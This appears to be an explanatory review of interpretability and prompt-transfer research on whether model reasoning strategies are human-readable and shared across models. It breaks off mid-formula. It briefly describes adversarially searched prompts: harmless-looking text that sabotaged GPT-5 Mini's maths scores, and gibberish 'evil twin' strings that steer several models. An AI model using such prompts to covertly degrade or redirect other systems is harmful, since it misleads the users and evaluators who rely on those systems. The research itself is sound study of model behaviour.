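# Can the reasoning strategies of language models be stated in human-readable form, and are they the same across models?

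## What is a reasoning strategy in a language model, and what would it mean to state one?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on next-token prediction, in which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Later training turns it into an assistant or rewards it for solving hard problems, but it still produces its output one token at a time. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Many models write out some working before answering, which is called the chain of thought.

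A reasoning strategy is a procedure that a model follows to get from a problem to an answer. Models learn these procedures during training rather than having them programmed in, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that they arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Whether a person can write such a procedure down, and whether a description that fits one model also fits others, depends on what counts as a description and as a fit.

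### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which stay fixed afterwards. The model uses them to compute other numbers, called activations, from each prompt it is given. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual picture of how the layers work together. Each position in the text has a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information from one position to another. The layers between them, called MLPs, process the information at each position using many simple units called neurons.

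A circuit is a subset of these parts that together carry out a particular task. Elhage and colleagues compared searching for circuits to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read.

To check whether a part does what it seems to do, researchers use interventions, which means they change an input or an activation and watch the output. In an example from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, correctly names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the internal activity that stands for Texas with the activity that stands for California, the model answered Sacramento. So at least some of the time, the model identifies the state first and uses it to find the capital.

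### One sum at three levels

A person who wants a model to solve 36 + 59 in a certain way can put the method in the prompt: add the ones digits, carry a 1 if the total exceeds nine, then add the tens. This is a strategy stated as an instruction, and prompts in practical use contain many of them. *Beyond the Answer* (Pandey, Ye and Li, 2026) includes several for proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. One is to prove an inequality by rewriting it as 0 ≤ x − y and then using squares to show that the right-hand side cannot be negative, which is advice a mathematics teacher might also give. But an instruction like this only describes what its writer wants the model to do, and the model may not do it.

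One can also read what the model writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, got 95, and then asked how it had reached the answer. The model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. This is an explanation after the fact and not a chain of thought, because the model had already given its answer. If it had written the steps first, it could have used them to produce the answer.

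The same researchers then traced the activations. They built a more legible stand-in for the network, replacing its neurons with 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept. For 36 + 59, the features form two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer: something near 36 plus something near 60 makes something near 92. The other handles only the last digits and works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. In this account, the two results combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5, without any step that carries a 1.

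An intervention supports the table. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model predicted years in academic citations, where a journal's volume number and founding year determine the year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. However, the stand-in only approximates the real network, and they estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

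The levels give different descriptions of this sum, but they can also match. Suppose the task is to plan a short route that starts in city A. The instruction might be "always go next to the nearest city you have not visited". The written working might include the fact that C is the closest to A. In the activations, the statement would be a direction in the residual stream associated with picking the nearest city. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) found this step both in the written working of Microsoft's Phi-4 and as a cluster in its activations. When they added a matching vector to the residual stream, the model proposed more nearest-neighbour routes. A small, reusable step like this is called a reasoning primitive.

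### What "human-readable" can mean

The phrase covers at least four properties that a description might have:

1. The words are intelligible.
2. The description is true of the model.
3. A person can use it to predict what the model will do with new inputs.
4. A person can carry out the strategy.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal mechanism. For example, schoolchildren can understand and use the carrying method for 36 + 59, and it gives the same answer as the model on every sum the model gets right. But if the traced paths are even roughly correct, Claude 3.5 Haiku did not use that method to arrive at 95.

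It is possible to predict a model's behavior without knowing the mechanism behind it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The people who ran the test had expected something like this from the training objective alone, because a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct output is common text, and "30" presumably appears more often than "29". Someone who knows only this rule can predict where the model will make mistakes on other lists without knowing how it counts.

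An account can also be true of a model without helping a reader predict what the model will do. A complete printout of the model's weights, with the rules for combining them, is true by construction and in principle predicts everything the model will do, but no one could read it or work through it by hand in a lifetime. Even a readable account of the mechanism may predict little, because each graph that Lindsey and colleagues draw describes the computation on a single prompt. A graph for 36 + 59 may not describe how the model adds longer numbers.

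Understanding a strategy is different from being able to carry it out. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helices, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. A reader who remembers some school trigonometry can follow this method, but it would be impractical for everyday addition.

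Researchers disagree about which of these properties should determine whether an explanation is faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and guesses how the model will answer a slightly altered question. The explanation counts as faithful if it improves the guesses. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets a stricter standard for accounts of a model's mechanism. Such an account must make testable predictions, refer to real entities inside the model, and give a step-by-step causal chain from input to output. The rule about common numbers would do well on the prediction test but fail the stricter standard, since it refers to nothing inside GPT-4. Which standard is preferable depends on the use. Prediction may be enough for someone deciding whether to trust a model's next answer, but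 someone who wants to repair the model, or to know how it will behave in conditions unlike any test, has more reason to ask for the mechanism.

### What "the same across models" can mean

A strategy is invariant if it stays the same when one model replaces another. The weakest form of invariance is that both models give the same answer. If two models both output 95 for the same addition problem, that shows they can add but reveals almost nothing about how they do it.

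An instruction that raises one model's score might also raise another's. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the models share a strategy. "Check your result before you answer" could help two models that make quite different errors and do different things when told to check.

Even if different models write out the same steps, they may not compute the answer in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain its sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do them by a separate process. Models from different companies were trained on many of the same explanations, so one would expect all of them to write about carrying the 1, whatever they compute.

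The last of these, the internal algorithm, is the hardest to pin down. It is probably what most people have in mind when they ask whether two models reason alike. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave identically even though every activation vector looked different. Any sensible comparison therefore has to ignore such changes of coordinates.

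A statement of a strategy also has to fix a level of detail. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once using whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) as the parts and once using individual neurons. They built a shared circuit for each task from the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. With components, the shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for any one example. With neurons, the figure was 3.9%, so the circuit for a task varied greatly from one example to the next. The component circuits were more consistent, but they did little to distinguish one task from another. Knocking out another task's circuit hurt a model nearly as much as knocking out the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

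The circuit found also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani used two methods, and for the same task in the same model, the two circuits shared only 23% of their combined components. The first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A difference found between two models could therefore easily come from the methods used.

Addition shows how hard it can be to tell whether two descriptions refer to the same strategy. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe sounds different from the size estimate and digit table in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes something closer to the helix in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with numbers laid out on circles. These may be different algorithms, but part of the difference could be in the researchers' vocabulary, since last digits repeat every ten numbers and so can also be described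 as a circle.

### Where the question comes from

The idea that one system allows several correct descriptions is much older than language models. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), David Marr argued from the study of vision that the nervous system needs explaining at four nearly independent levels. By 1982 he had reduced them to three, which are the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. In the standard example, a cash register, the problem is addition and its laws, the algorithm is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine, and the parts are wires and transistors (University of Edinburgh, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*).

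Ku and colleagues apply the three-level scheme to language models, with the training objective at the top and the artificial neurons at the bottom. An instruction, a piece of written working and a trace of the activations are better seen as three attempts to describe the middle level, the algorithm, from different kinds of evidence. They do not correspond one to one with the three levels. The scheme also explains why matching answers are weak evidence of a shared algorithm. A cash register and Claude 3.5 Haiku can both add numbers, but only the cash register does it by carrying digits.

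The idea that separate networks might share their inner workings comes from a more recent paper, *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied networks that classify images. They made three claims that they called speculative, the third of which, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was a handful of low-level features, such as curve detectors, that kept appearing in networks of different design. They wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

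Pandey and colleagues brought the two ideas together in March 2026. They used a program to search for the best prompt for one model, found that the winning prompt did not reliably help three others, and suspected that advanced AI might reason by a collection of habits specific to each task and model. In their closing paragraph, they ask future researchers to identify "reasoning primitives", which they describe as "logical structures invariant across models", and warn that people will need new tools if machines develop a logic that humans cannot understand. They call the work preliminary, and the request goes beyond their evidence, since their experiment tested only prompts. They also do not say whether the structure that should stay the same across models is a line in a prompt, a step in a chain of thought or a direction in the residual stream.

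## Do prompts tuned for one model help another?

A person who writes a strategy into a prompt seldom knows which words will help a particular model most. Prompt optimisation uses a program to search for the instructions that give the model the highest score on a task. Pandey and colleagues treat the resulting text as a clue to how the model reasons. If they are right, giving the same text to a second model is an easy way to check whether the two models reason alike.

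A prompt tuned for one model usually does worse on a second model than a prompt tuned for the second model, but it often still does better than an untuned prompt. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026, and their conclusions seem to conflict, in large part because they compared the borrowed prompt with different baselines.

### How a program searches for a prompt

Pandey and colleagues used a simplified version of a method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. GEPA starts from a short seed prompt and repeats one cycle:

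1. Choose a prompt from the pool of prompts found so far.
2. Run the model with this prompt on a few training problems. Save everything the model writes, together with any comments from the grading software, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Show this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same problems. If the score goes up, add the prompt to the pool and score it on a separate set of validation problems.

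When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation problems. Agrawal and colleagues call the method reflective because of the written diagnosis in step 3.

"Pareto" describes how the program chooses in step 1. One prompt dominates another if it scores at least as well on every validation problem and better on at least one. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only problem 4. A dominates B, so the program discards B. It keeps C, despite its having the worst average, because C may contain advice that A lacks. The program then picks at random among the remaining prompts, favouring those with the top score on many problems. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, this rule raised the average score by 12.44 points. Always rewriting the current best prompt raised it by 6.05,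 because the search tended to get stuck on the first good strategy it found.

A language model writes each revision, so the resulting prompts are in ordinary English, unlike the strings that some other search methods produce. One task was to answer questions by searching a set of documents twice. The seed prompt for the second search was a single line naming the inputs and the output. The version GEPA produced for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini describes a strategy that a person could also follow. It explains that the first search tends to cover only one of the things the question is about, and that the missing document often concerns something broader. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

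### The "local logic" experiment

Pandey and colleagues ran their version entirely on DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model. In each round they tried a prompt on a sample of problems, had the model criticise the failures and rewrite the prompt, and kept the non-dominated prompts plus the newest one. They took the problems from a set they call Algebra, which consists of olympiad-style theorems to prove in Lean, and from GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

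During the search, the prompts roughly doubled in length and went from describing the task to coaching the model on how to do it. The final Lean prompt recommends testing a statement on small numbers before trying to prove it. If the statement is false, the model should prove the counterexample and leave the original theorem openly unproved. The prompt also warns that a standard Lean tool for inequalities fails on complex numbers, which have no order, and names an alternative. It includes a seven-step recipe for a type of problem about irrational numbers, built around Eisenstein's criterion, a test that can show a polynomial does not factor. The later GPQA prompts included equally specific advice, for example on counting loops in quantum field theory.

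They then gave the final prompts, unchanged, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Z.ai's GLM 5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For comparison, each model also ran with the seed prompt and with two hand-written prompts, one simple and one detailed. Every score they report is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that each one rests on 36 problems. On that assumption, the models solved this many:

| Model and task | Simple, hand-written | Detailed, hand-written | Seed | Evolved |
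|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Lean | 31 | 35 | 33 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GPQA | 33 | 33 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Lean | 18 | 17 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, GPQA | 33 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| GLM 5, Lean | 33 | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| GLM 5, GPQA | 33 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Lean | 11 | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPQA | 28 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

The evolved prompts were the best of the four for DeepSeek on both tasks. With other models, they were clearly the best only once, for GPT-5.4-mini on Lean, and the detailed hand-written prompt did better in three cases. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the gains come from habits specific to one model, which they call "local" logic, and suggest that the evolved prompts capture patterns specific to DeepSeek's architecture.

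The differences are too small to support this. The hand-written prompt scored higher in three cases, each time by a single problem. The largest change with a borrowed prompt was an improvement. GPT-5.4-mini solved four more Lean problems with the evolved prompt than with the hand-written one, going from 50.00% to 61.11%. Even that gain could be partly luck, since a score near 50% on 36 problems has a standard error of about 8 points.

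The evolved prompts look fairly portable when compared with the seed prompt. On the three other models, they did better than the seed in four of the six cases and equally well in the other two. GPT-5.4-mini gained more on Lean than DeepSeek did, four problems against three, though DeepSeek had only three left to gain.

The comparison with the hand-written prompt has another weakness. The detailed hand-written prompt shares much with the evolved one, including several tips about Lean and a section headed "Handling False Statements" that gives the same advice. Pandey and colleagues describe that section as something the search introduced. If they wrote the detailed prompt with the evolved one in view, they were partly comparing the evolved prompt with a shorter version of itself.

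The contents of the prompt also fit poorly with the idea that each model has its own private logic. For example, the prompt states that a certain Lean tool cannot handle complex numbers, which is true for any model using Lean. A model that already knows this gains nothing from reading it, so a prompt full of such facts could help one model and not another even if both reason the same way.

The experiment did not include prompts tuned for the other three models, so it doesn't show how far the prompt tuned for DeepSeek falls short of the best prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or whether a search on Claude Sonnet would have found much the same text.

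### The transfer gap

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, define the missing quantity. Let A(R, p) be the score of model R on a task with prompt p. Let pₛ be the best prompt for a source model S, and pᵣ the best prompt for the model R that receives it. The transfer gap is

Δ(S → R) = A(R, pₛ) − A(R, pᵣ).

By this definition, the gap can never be above zero, because no prompt scores higher than the best one. A measured gap can still be above zero, because the search may not have found the best prompt.

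The main example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 79.47% with a prompt tuned for it and 68.70% with one tuned for OpenAI's GPT-5, a drop of 10.77 points. GPT-5 had a much smaller drop of 2.44 points, from 99.39% with its own prompt to 96.95% with Llama's.

A gap of this size does not mean that the borrowed prompt did harm. If p₀ is an ordinary untuned prompt, the gap equals the gain from the borrowed prompt minus the gain from the model's own:

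Δ(S → R) = [A(R, pₛ) − A(R, p₀)] − [A(R, pᵣ) − A(R, p₀)].

Wang and colleagues report that Llama scored 68.7% with the default prompt, the same as with GPT-5's prompt. If these scores are taken at face value, the first bracket is zero, and the whole gap is improvement that Llama did not get.

Prompts also transferred poorly within model families. A prompt tuned for the 70-billion-parameter Llama did not suit the 8-billion-parameter version, and the same was true between two sizes of Qwen3. On xCodeEval, a harder programming test, some of these transferred prompts led to scores 50 to 70% lower than the model reached with its own prompt. Models in the same family share most of their design and much of their training, so differences in architecture probably don't explain losses that large.

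Most of the team works at Accenture, a consulting company with a commercial interest in helping clients switch between models, and the paper presents a tool for the problem it measures. The tool, also called PromptBridge, tunes prompts for both models on 54 practice tasks, has GPT-5 summarise how the two sets differ, then uses the summary to rewrite prompts for new tasks. Llama scored 79.88% on HumanEval with a prompt for GPT-4o that the tool had rewritten, as well as it did with the prompt tuned for it directly.

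The summary came from other programming tasks, so it is unlikely to have contained a method specific to the HumanEval problems. Asking GPT-5 to improve the prompt for Llama, even without practice data, brought the score to 78.66%. Most of Llama's ten-point gap therefore seems to come from general matters of presentation. Wang and colleagues' tuning method also rewards presentation directly, since a fifth of the score that guides its search depends on things like valid syntax and whether the code defines the function under the required name.

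Prompts for agents, which use tools to work through long tasks, are more like manuals, and there is less evidence that they transfer. Wang and colleagues tuned a prompt for GPT-4o on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 15% to 18.75%, a gain of three tasks. OpenAI's o3 did no better with this prompt than with the default one. On a travel-planning test with 180 requests, o3 produced three acceptable plans (1.67%) with the default prompts and one (0.56%) with prompts tuned for GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, o3 solved 27% more tasks when a prompt from o4-mini was translated for it than when the prompt was copied word for word. Only this last test, with 500 tasks, is large enough to conclude much from.

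### When borrowed prompts help

Agrawal and colleagues ran a transfer test of their own and came away optimistic. They tuned prompts on Qwen3-8B and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model from another company. Because they had also tuned prompts for GPT-4.1-mini itself, their figures yield both the gain over an untuned prompt and the transfer gap:

| Task | Untuned | Qwen's prompt | Own prompt | Gain from Qwen's prompt | Transfer gap |
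|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 38.00 | 65.67 | 69.00 | +27.67 | −3.33 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 47.79 | 49.83 | 52.72 | +2.04 | −2.89 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 46.33 | 54.67 | 51.67 | +8.34 | +3.00 |
| PUPA (getting help without revealing private data) | 78.57 | 90.05 | 94.47 | +11.48 | −4.42 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.33 | 52.67 | 59.33 | +3.34 | −6.66 |
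| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 59.31 | 64.13 | +1.11 | −4.82 |
| Average | 53.03 | 62.03 | 65.22 | +9.00 | −3.19 |

The same experiment can be cited as evidence that prompts transfer or that they don't. Prompts tuned on Qwen improved GPT-4.1-mini about three quarters as much as prompts tuned on GPT-4.1-mini itself. They also beat the prompts that three rival optimisers had tuned directly on GPT-4.1-mini. On HoVer, the search on Qwen found a better prompt for GPT-4.1-mini than the search on GPT-4.1-mini did.

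The gain varies by kind of task. More than half of the total comes from HotpotQA, where the untuned prompt barely explained the task and the tuned one described how to look for a missing document. On the two mathematics sets, which are closest to what people usually mean by reasoning, the prompts tuned for Qwen gave GPT-4.1-mini only a third and a fifth of the gain it got from prompts tuned for it. These fractions are rough, since AIME-2025 has just 30 problems. The same prompts had also raised Qwen's own scores by only 4.67 and 3.25 points, so there was little gain to transfer.

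In October 2026, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues published a larger test, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They gave eight models 559 chess puzzles, starting each model with a one-sentence prompt that asked for the single best move. They tuned the prompts with six optimisers, including GEPA, then ran the best prompt from each of seven models on the other seven. (The eighth, GPT-5.6 Luna, had no improved prompt to test.) Of the 49 combinations, 31 raised the receiving model's score above its baseline, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged.

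The balance of gains and losses depends heavily on one prompt, tuned for Jev 1.13, which solved only 7.27% of the puzzles before tuning. That prompt improved all seven other models. Without it, the count is 24 gains and 16 losses. Some of the changes are tiny. The smallest gain from Jev's prompt was 0.18 points, or one puzzle. The largest was 3.10 points, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rose from 14.49% to 17.59%. None of the six optimisers averaged above 16.28% when tuning directly on that model.

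Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite shows the opposite pattern. Its score rose more than any other model's, by 7.57 points with the best optimiser, but the prompt tuned for it made five of the seven other models worse. So how much a prompt helps the model it was tuned for is a poor guide to how much it will help others.

The chess results also show that a tuned prompt can fail even on the model it was tuned for. Four of the eight models showed no statistically significant gain from any optimiser. One optimiser, which only adds worked examples, lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.72% to 23.20%. The tuned prompts that Lesort and colleagues tried in actual play did not clearly improve the models' moves, so a prompt can also fail to carry over to a related task on the same model.

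In one test, models did slightly worse on average with prompts tuned for other models than with untuned prompts. For an appendix to *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues used GEPA to tune a prompt for each of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The task was to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. They then tested each model on 400 questions with every other model's prompt. Accuracy was 1.4% lower on average than with the models' ordinary prompts, and an average of 90.4% of a model's answers stayed the same. The result often depended on the direction of transfer, so one model's prompt could help a second model even when the second model's prompt did not help the first.

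This result is a comparison with the baseline, not a transfer gap, so it conflicts with the nine-point gain that Agrawal and colleagues found. The difference may come from the tasks. Choosing between support, contradiction and neither needs little explanation, whereas the document searches that produced much of the nine-point gain need a lot. Chlenski and colleagues also tuned their prompts for only 20 steps, on batches of 20 examples, so the prompts may have picked up quirks and little useful advice.

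### Formatting, advice and room to improve

Researchers knew well before 2025 that changing the wording, formatting or order of examples in a prompt could change a model's score. Wang and colleagues credit MAPO, a 2024 method, with first showing that different models need different prompts. The newer work gives some idea of which parts of a prompt are sensitive to changes.

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into three parts. The first defines what the task means, such as what counts as the colour of a shirt. The second fixes the structure of the output, such as which fields a record must have and what to enter when information is missing. The third covers a particular provider's conventions, such as how to mark the system's instructions. The Amazon team's task was to extract product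 details from a shopping catalogue with 128,000 labelled examples.

They kept the first part word for word and used a program to adapt the other two to each new model. They measured performance with F1, which combines how many details a model finds with how many of those are right. Compared with copying the whole prompt, adapting it raised text-only F1 by about 1.4 points for two of Amazon's models, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, and by about half a point for Nova Premier and two Claude models. Copying the prompt unchanged was therefore only slightly worse here, and the difference was smallest for the models that were already doing best.

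Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a task transfers reliably between models, while structure and conventions need to be adapted. Adapting structure and conventions did help every model. The evidence that meaning transfers is weaker, because they kept the task description fixed by design. A direct test would also tune the description for each model and see whether the score rose further.

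Formatting alone can change a model's score substantially. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA backwards, searching for harmless-looking instructions that would lower a score. The search produced a prompt that mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins with a strict rule for how to write the final answer. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems fell from 76% to 10%. The model ended most responses with the placeholder from the rule instead of its answer, so its mathematics may have been as good as before. A score can also rise for an equally shallow reason. In the chess study, 9% of the moves Meta's Muse Spark made without a tuned prompt were illegal or unreadable to the grader, and a prompt that fixed only this could raise its score without improving its chess.

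This suggests one reason why Jev's prompt transferred so well. Jev picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so it cannot make formatting mistakes, and its score could rise only if it picked better moves. Any advice that survived the search had to be about chess. Flash Lite's best prompts, by contrast, were 78% worked examples and 22% chess advice. Examples may help only a model that can pick up the pattern in them. This is a guess from two prompts, but it could be tested by swapping the examples and the advice separately.

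How much detail the search keeps in a prompt may also affect how well it transfers. In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an optimiser that compresses the prompt whenever five rewrites in a row fail to help, merging repeated points and replacing rules about single cases with general ones. They report that its prompts, tuned on DeepSeek-V3, transfer to other models better than those of rival methods. We would expect this if part of a tuned prompt corrects mistakes particular to one model.

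Models also differ in how much of a prompt they need. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) took a prompt with worked examples of turning programming requests into logical formulas, and deleted pieces of the examples for as long as the model's output stayed correct. Across six open models, they could remove 65.3% of the characters on average, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Labels and logical expressions tended to remain, while ordinary prose tended to be deleted. When they tested the shortened prompts on the other models, some models' versions worked for most of the others, and some models could use almost any version. The study covers only one prompt and two test requests, but it suggests that whether a prompt transfers depends on the model receiving it as well as on the prompt itself.

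Model strength probably matters in a similar way. Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts from small models helped larger ones, while prompts from larger models hurt smaller ones. The results from Qwen to GPT-4.1-mini, from Llama to GPT-5, and from Jev to all the other models fit this pattern. Weak models may need more explicit instructions, which do stronger models little harm. However, high baseline scores explain part of the pattern. GPT-5 scores above 99% on HumanEval with its own prompt, so it has little room to improve, and the problems are so easy for it that another model's prompt is unlikely to lower its score much. DeepSeek-V3.2 was in the same position on Lean, where it went from solving 33 of 36 problems to solving all 36.

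### The same words, different effects

Chlenski and colleagues also checked, question by question, whether the same prompt affects different models in the same way. They took ten varied prompts from a single GEPA run on GPT-4.1, gave each one to all eleven models, and measured how far it shifted each model towards one answer or another. They then tested how well the shifts in one model predicted those in another.

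The new prompts made the models' answers more alike. Average agreement between two models, measured as the share of variation in one that the other accounts for, rose from 0.385 to 0.480. But the average agreement between the shifts in their answers was only 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company, had an agreement of 0.840 under these prompts, but their shifts had an agreement of only 0.095. Small shifts are noisy, which lowers these figures, and the task was a three-way classification with no long chain of reasoning. Still, if two models took the same strategy from the same instruction, one would expect the instruction to change their answers to many of the same questions.

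## Can text that people cannot read steer several models?

Some text that people cannot read can steer several models. Researchers have built strings that look like gibberish but that several models treat much like ordinary English. Other unreadable text works well on only one model. Some readable prompts also work well on only one model, while others work on several, so readability is a poor guide to whether a prompt will transfer.

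| | Works on other models | Works poorly on other models |
|---|---|---|
| People can read it | Prompts tuned on Qwen3-8B, which raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score by nine points | A chess prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which made five of seven other models worse |
| People cannot read it | Garbled versions of ordinary instructions, which models from several companies can answer | Lists of numbers that pass on a liking for cats to copies of the model that wrote them, but barely to a different model |

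The readable cases come from the tests by Agrawal and colleagues and by Lesort and colleagues. Among the unreadable cases, the garbled instructions are prompts, which do not change a model's weights, while the lists of numbers are training data, which does.

### Gibberish that does the work of a prompt

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) started with 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Describe the star formation process." For each instruction, they collected 100 responses from Vicuna-7B, a small open model. A program then searched for a different string that would make those responses as likely as possible. The string for the star instruction begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "of stars efect". They call such a string an evil twin because it has nearly the same effect as the original but makes no sense to a person.

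They measure how close a twin comes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let P(d | p) be the probability that the model writes response d after prompt p. The divergence of a candidate p from the original prompt p* is

D(p* ‖ p) = E[log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)],

where the average runs over the responses the model gives to p*. It is zero only if both prompts produce exactly the same distribution of responses. The first term does not depend on p, so the program can ignore it and look for the p that makes the collected responses most probable.

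For comparison, GPT-4 guessed the prompt from the same responses. Its guess for the star instruction was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which most people would accept as a paraphrase. The guess had a divergence of 16.3, while the twin had only 4.4. Across all 100 instructions, a search that started from GPT-4's guess found a prompt closer to the original than the guess about 92% of the time.

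Melamed and colleagues then gave Vicuna's twins to other models and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 (does not answer the original instruction at all) to 3 (answers it faithfully). Vicuna-7B itself got the top grade on 71 of the 100 twins. Gemini Pro got it on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. The other ten models ranged from 53 to 71.

This is an easier test than matching Vicuna's responses, since any good answer to the original instruction earns a 3. Many twins also keep the important words. For example, the twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil", and a capable model could guess the rest. Melamed and colleagues tested whether the unreadable text around such words matters by replacing single tokens with a placeholder. This generally changed the output more for twins than for ordinary prompts, so the unreadable text does have an effect. However, the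 test does not show which tokens matter when a twin is used on a different model, where the recognisable words may account for most of the effect.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, 2025) ran a test that separates the two better. They used Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B to search for garbled strings that both models could translate back into a given passage. Then they gave the strings to five other models, along with questions in plain English. One set of passages described things that do not exist, so that a model could not answer from memory. The other set was 100 easy arithmetic word problems. As a control, they shuffled the words of each passage and scattered special characters among them, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the sentence structure.

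| Average accuracy of the five other models | Ordinary text | Garbled string | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented things | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The shuffled words explain much of the success, but the searched strings did about 26 points better on both sets. So the search found something beyond keywords that models outside the search could also use. Llama-3-70B solved 75% of the garbled arithmetic problems and Gemma-2-9B only 41%, though both solved nearly all of them in ordinary English.

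*Unnatural language processing* (2023) suggests that the transformer design, combined with web training text that many models partly share, could explain why one model understands gibberish made for another. Duan and colleagues conclude from their own analysis that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. On that account, the strings are closer to garbled ordinary language than to a private language. Each was built to match an ordinary sentence, so none of them expresses an idea that people have no word for.

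The strings in both studies carry a request or some facts. Even in the arithmetic test, they contain the problem but no method for solving it. The experiments therefore don't show whether an unreadable string could give several models the same reasoning strategy.

### Readable words with an unrelated effect

A prompt can consist of vectors instead of words. A model turns each input token into a vector before the first layer, and a program can skip the tokens and adjust the vectors directly until the model does well on a task. The result is called a continuous prompt. To read it, researchers usually replace each vector with the word whose vector is closest.

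Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this reading can be almost anything. They trained continuous prompts for GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, on five classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. For each task they also picked 62 unrelated texts, which included instructions for other tasks and random sentences. The training minimised

task error + γ × distance from the chosen text,

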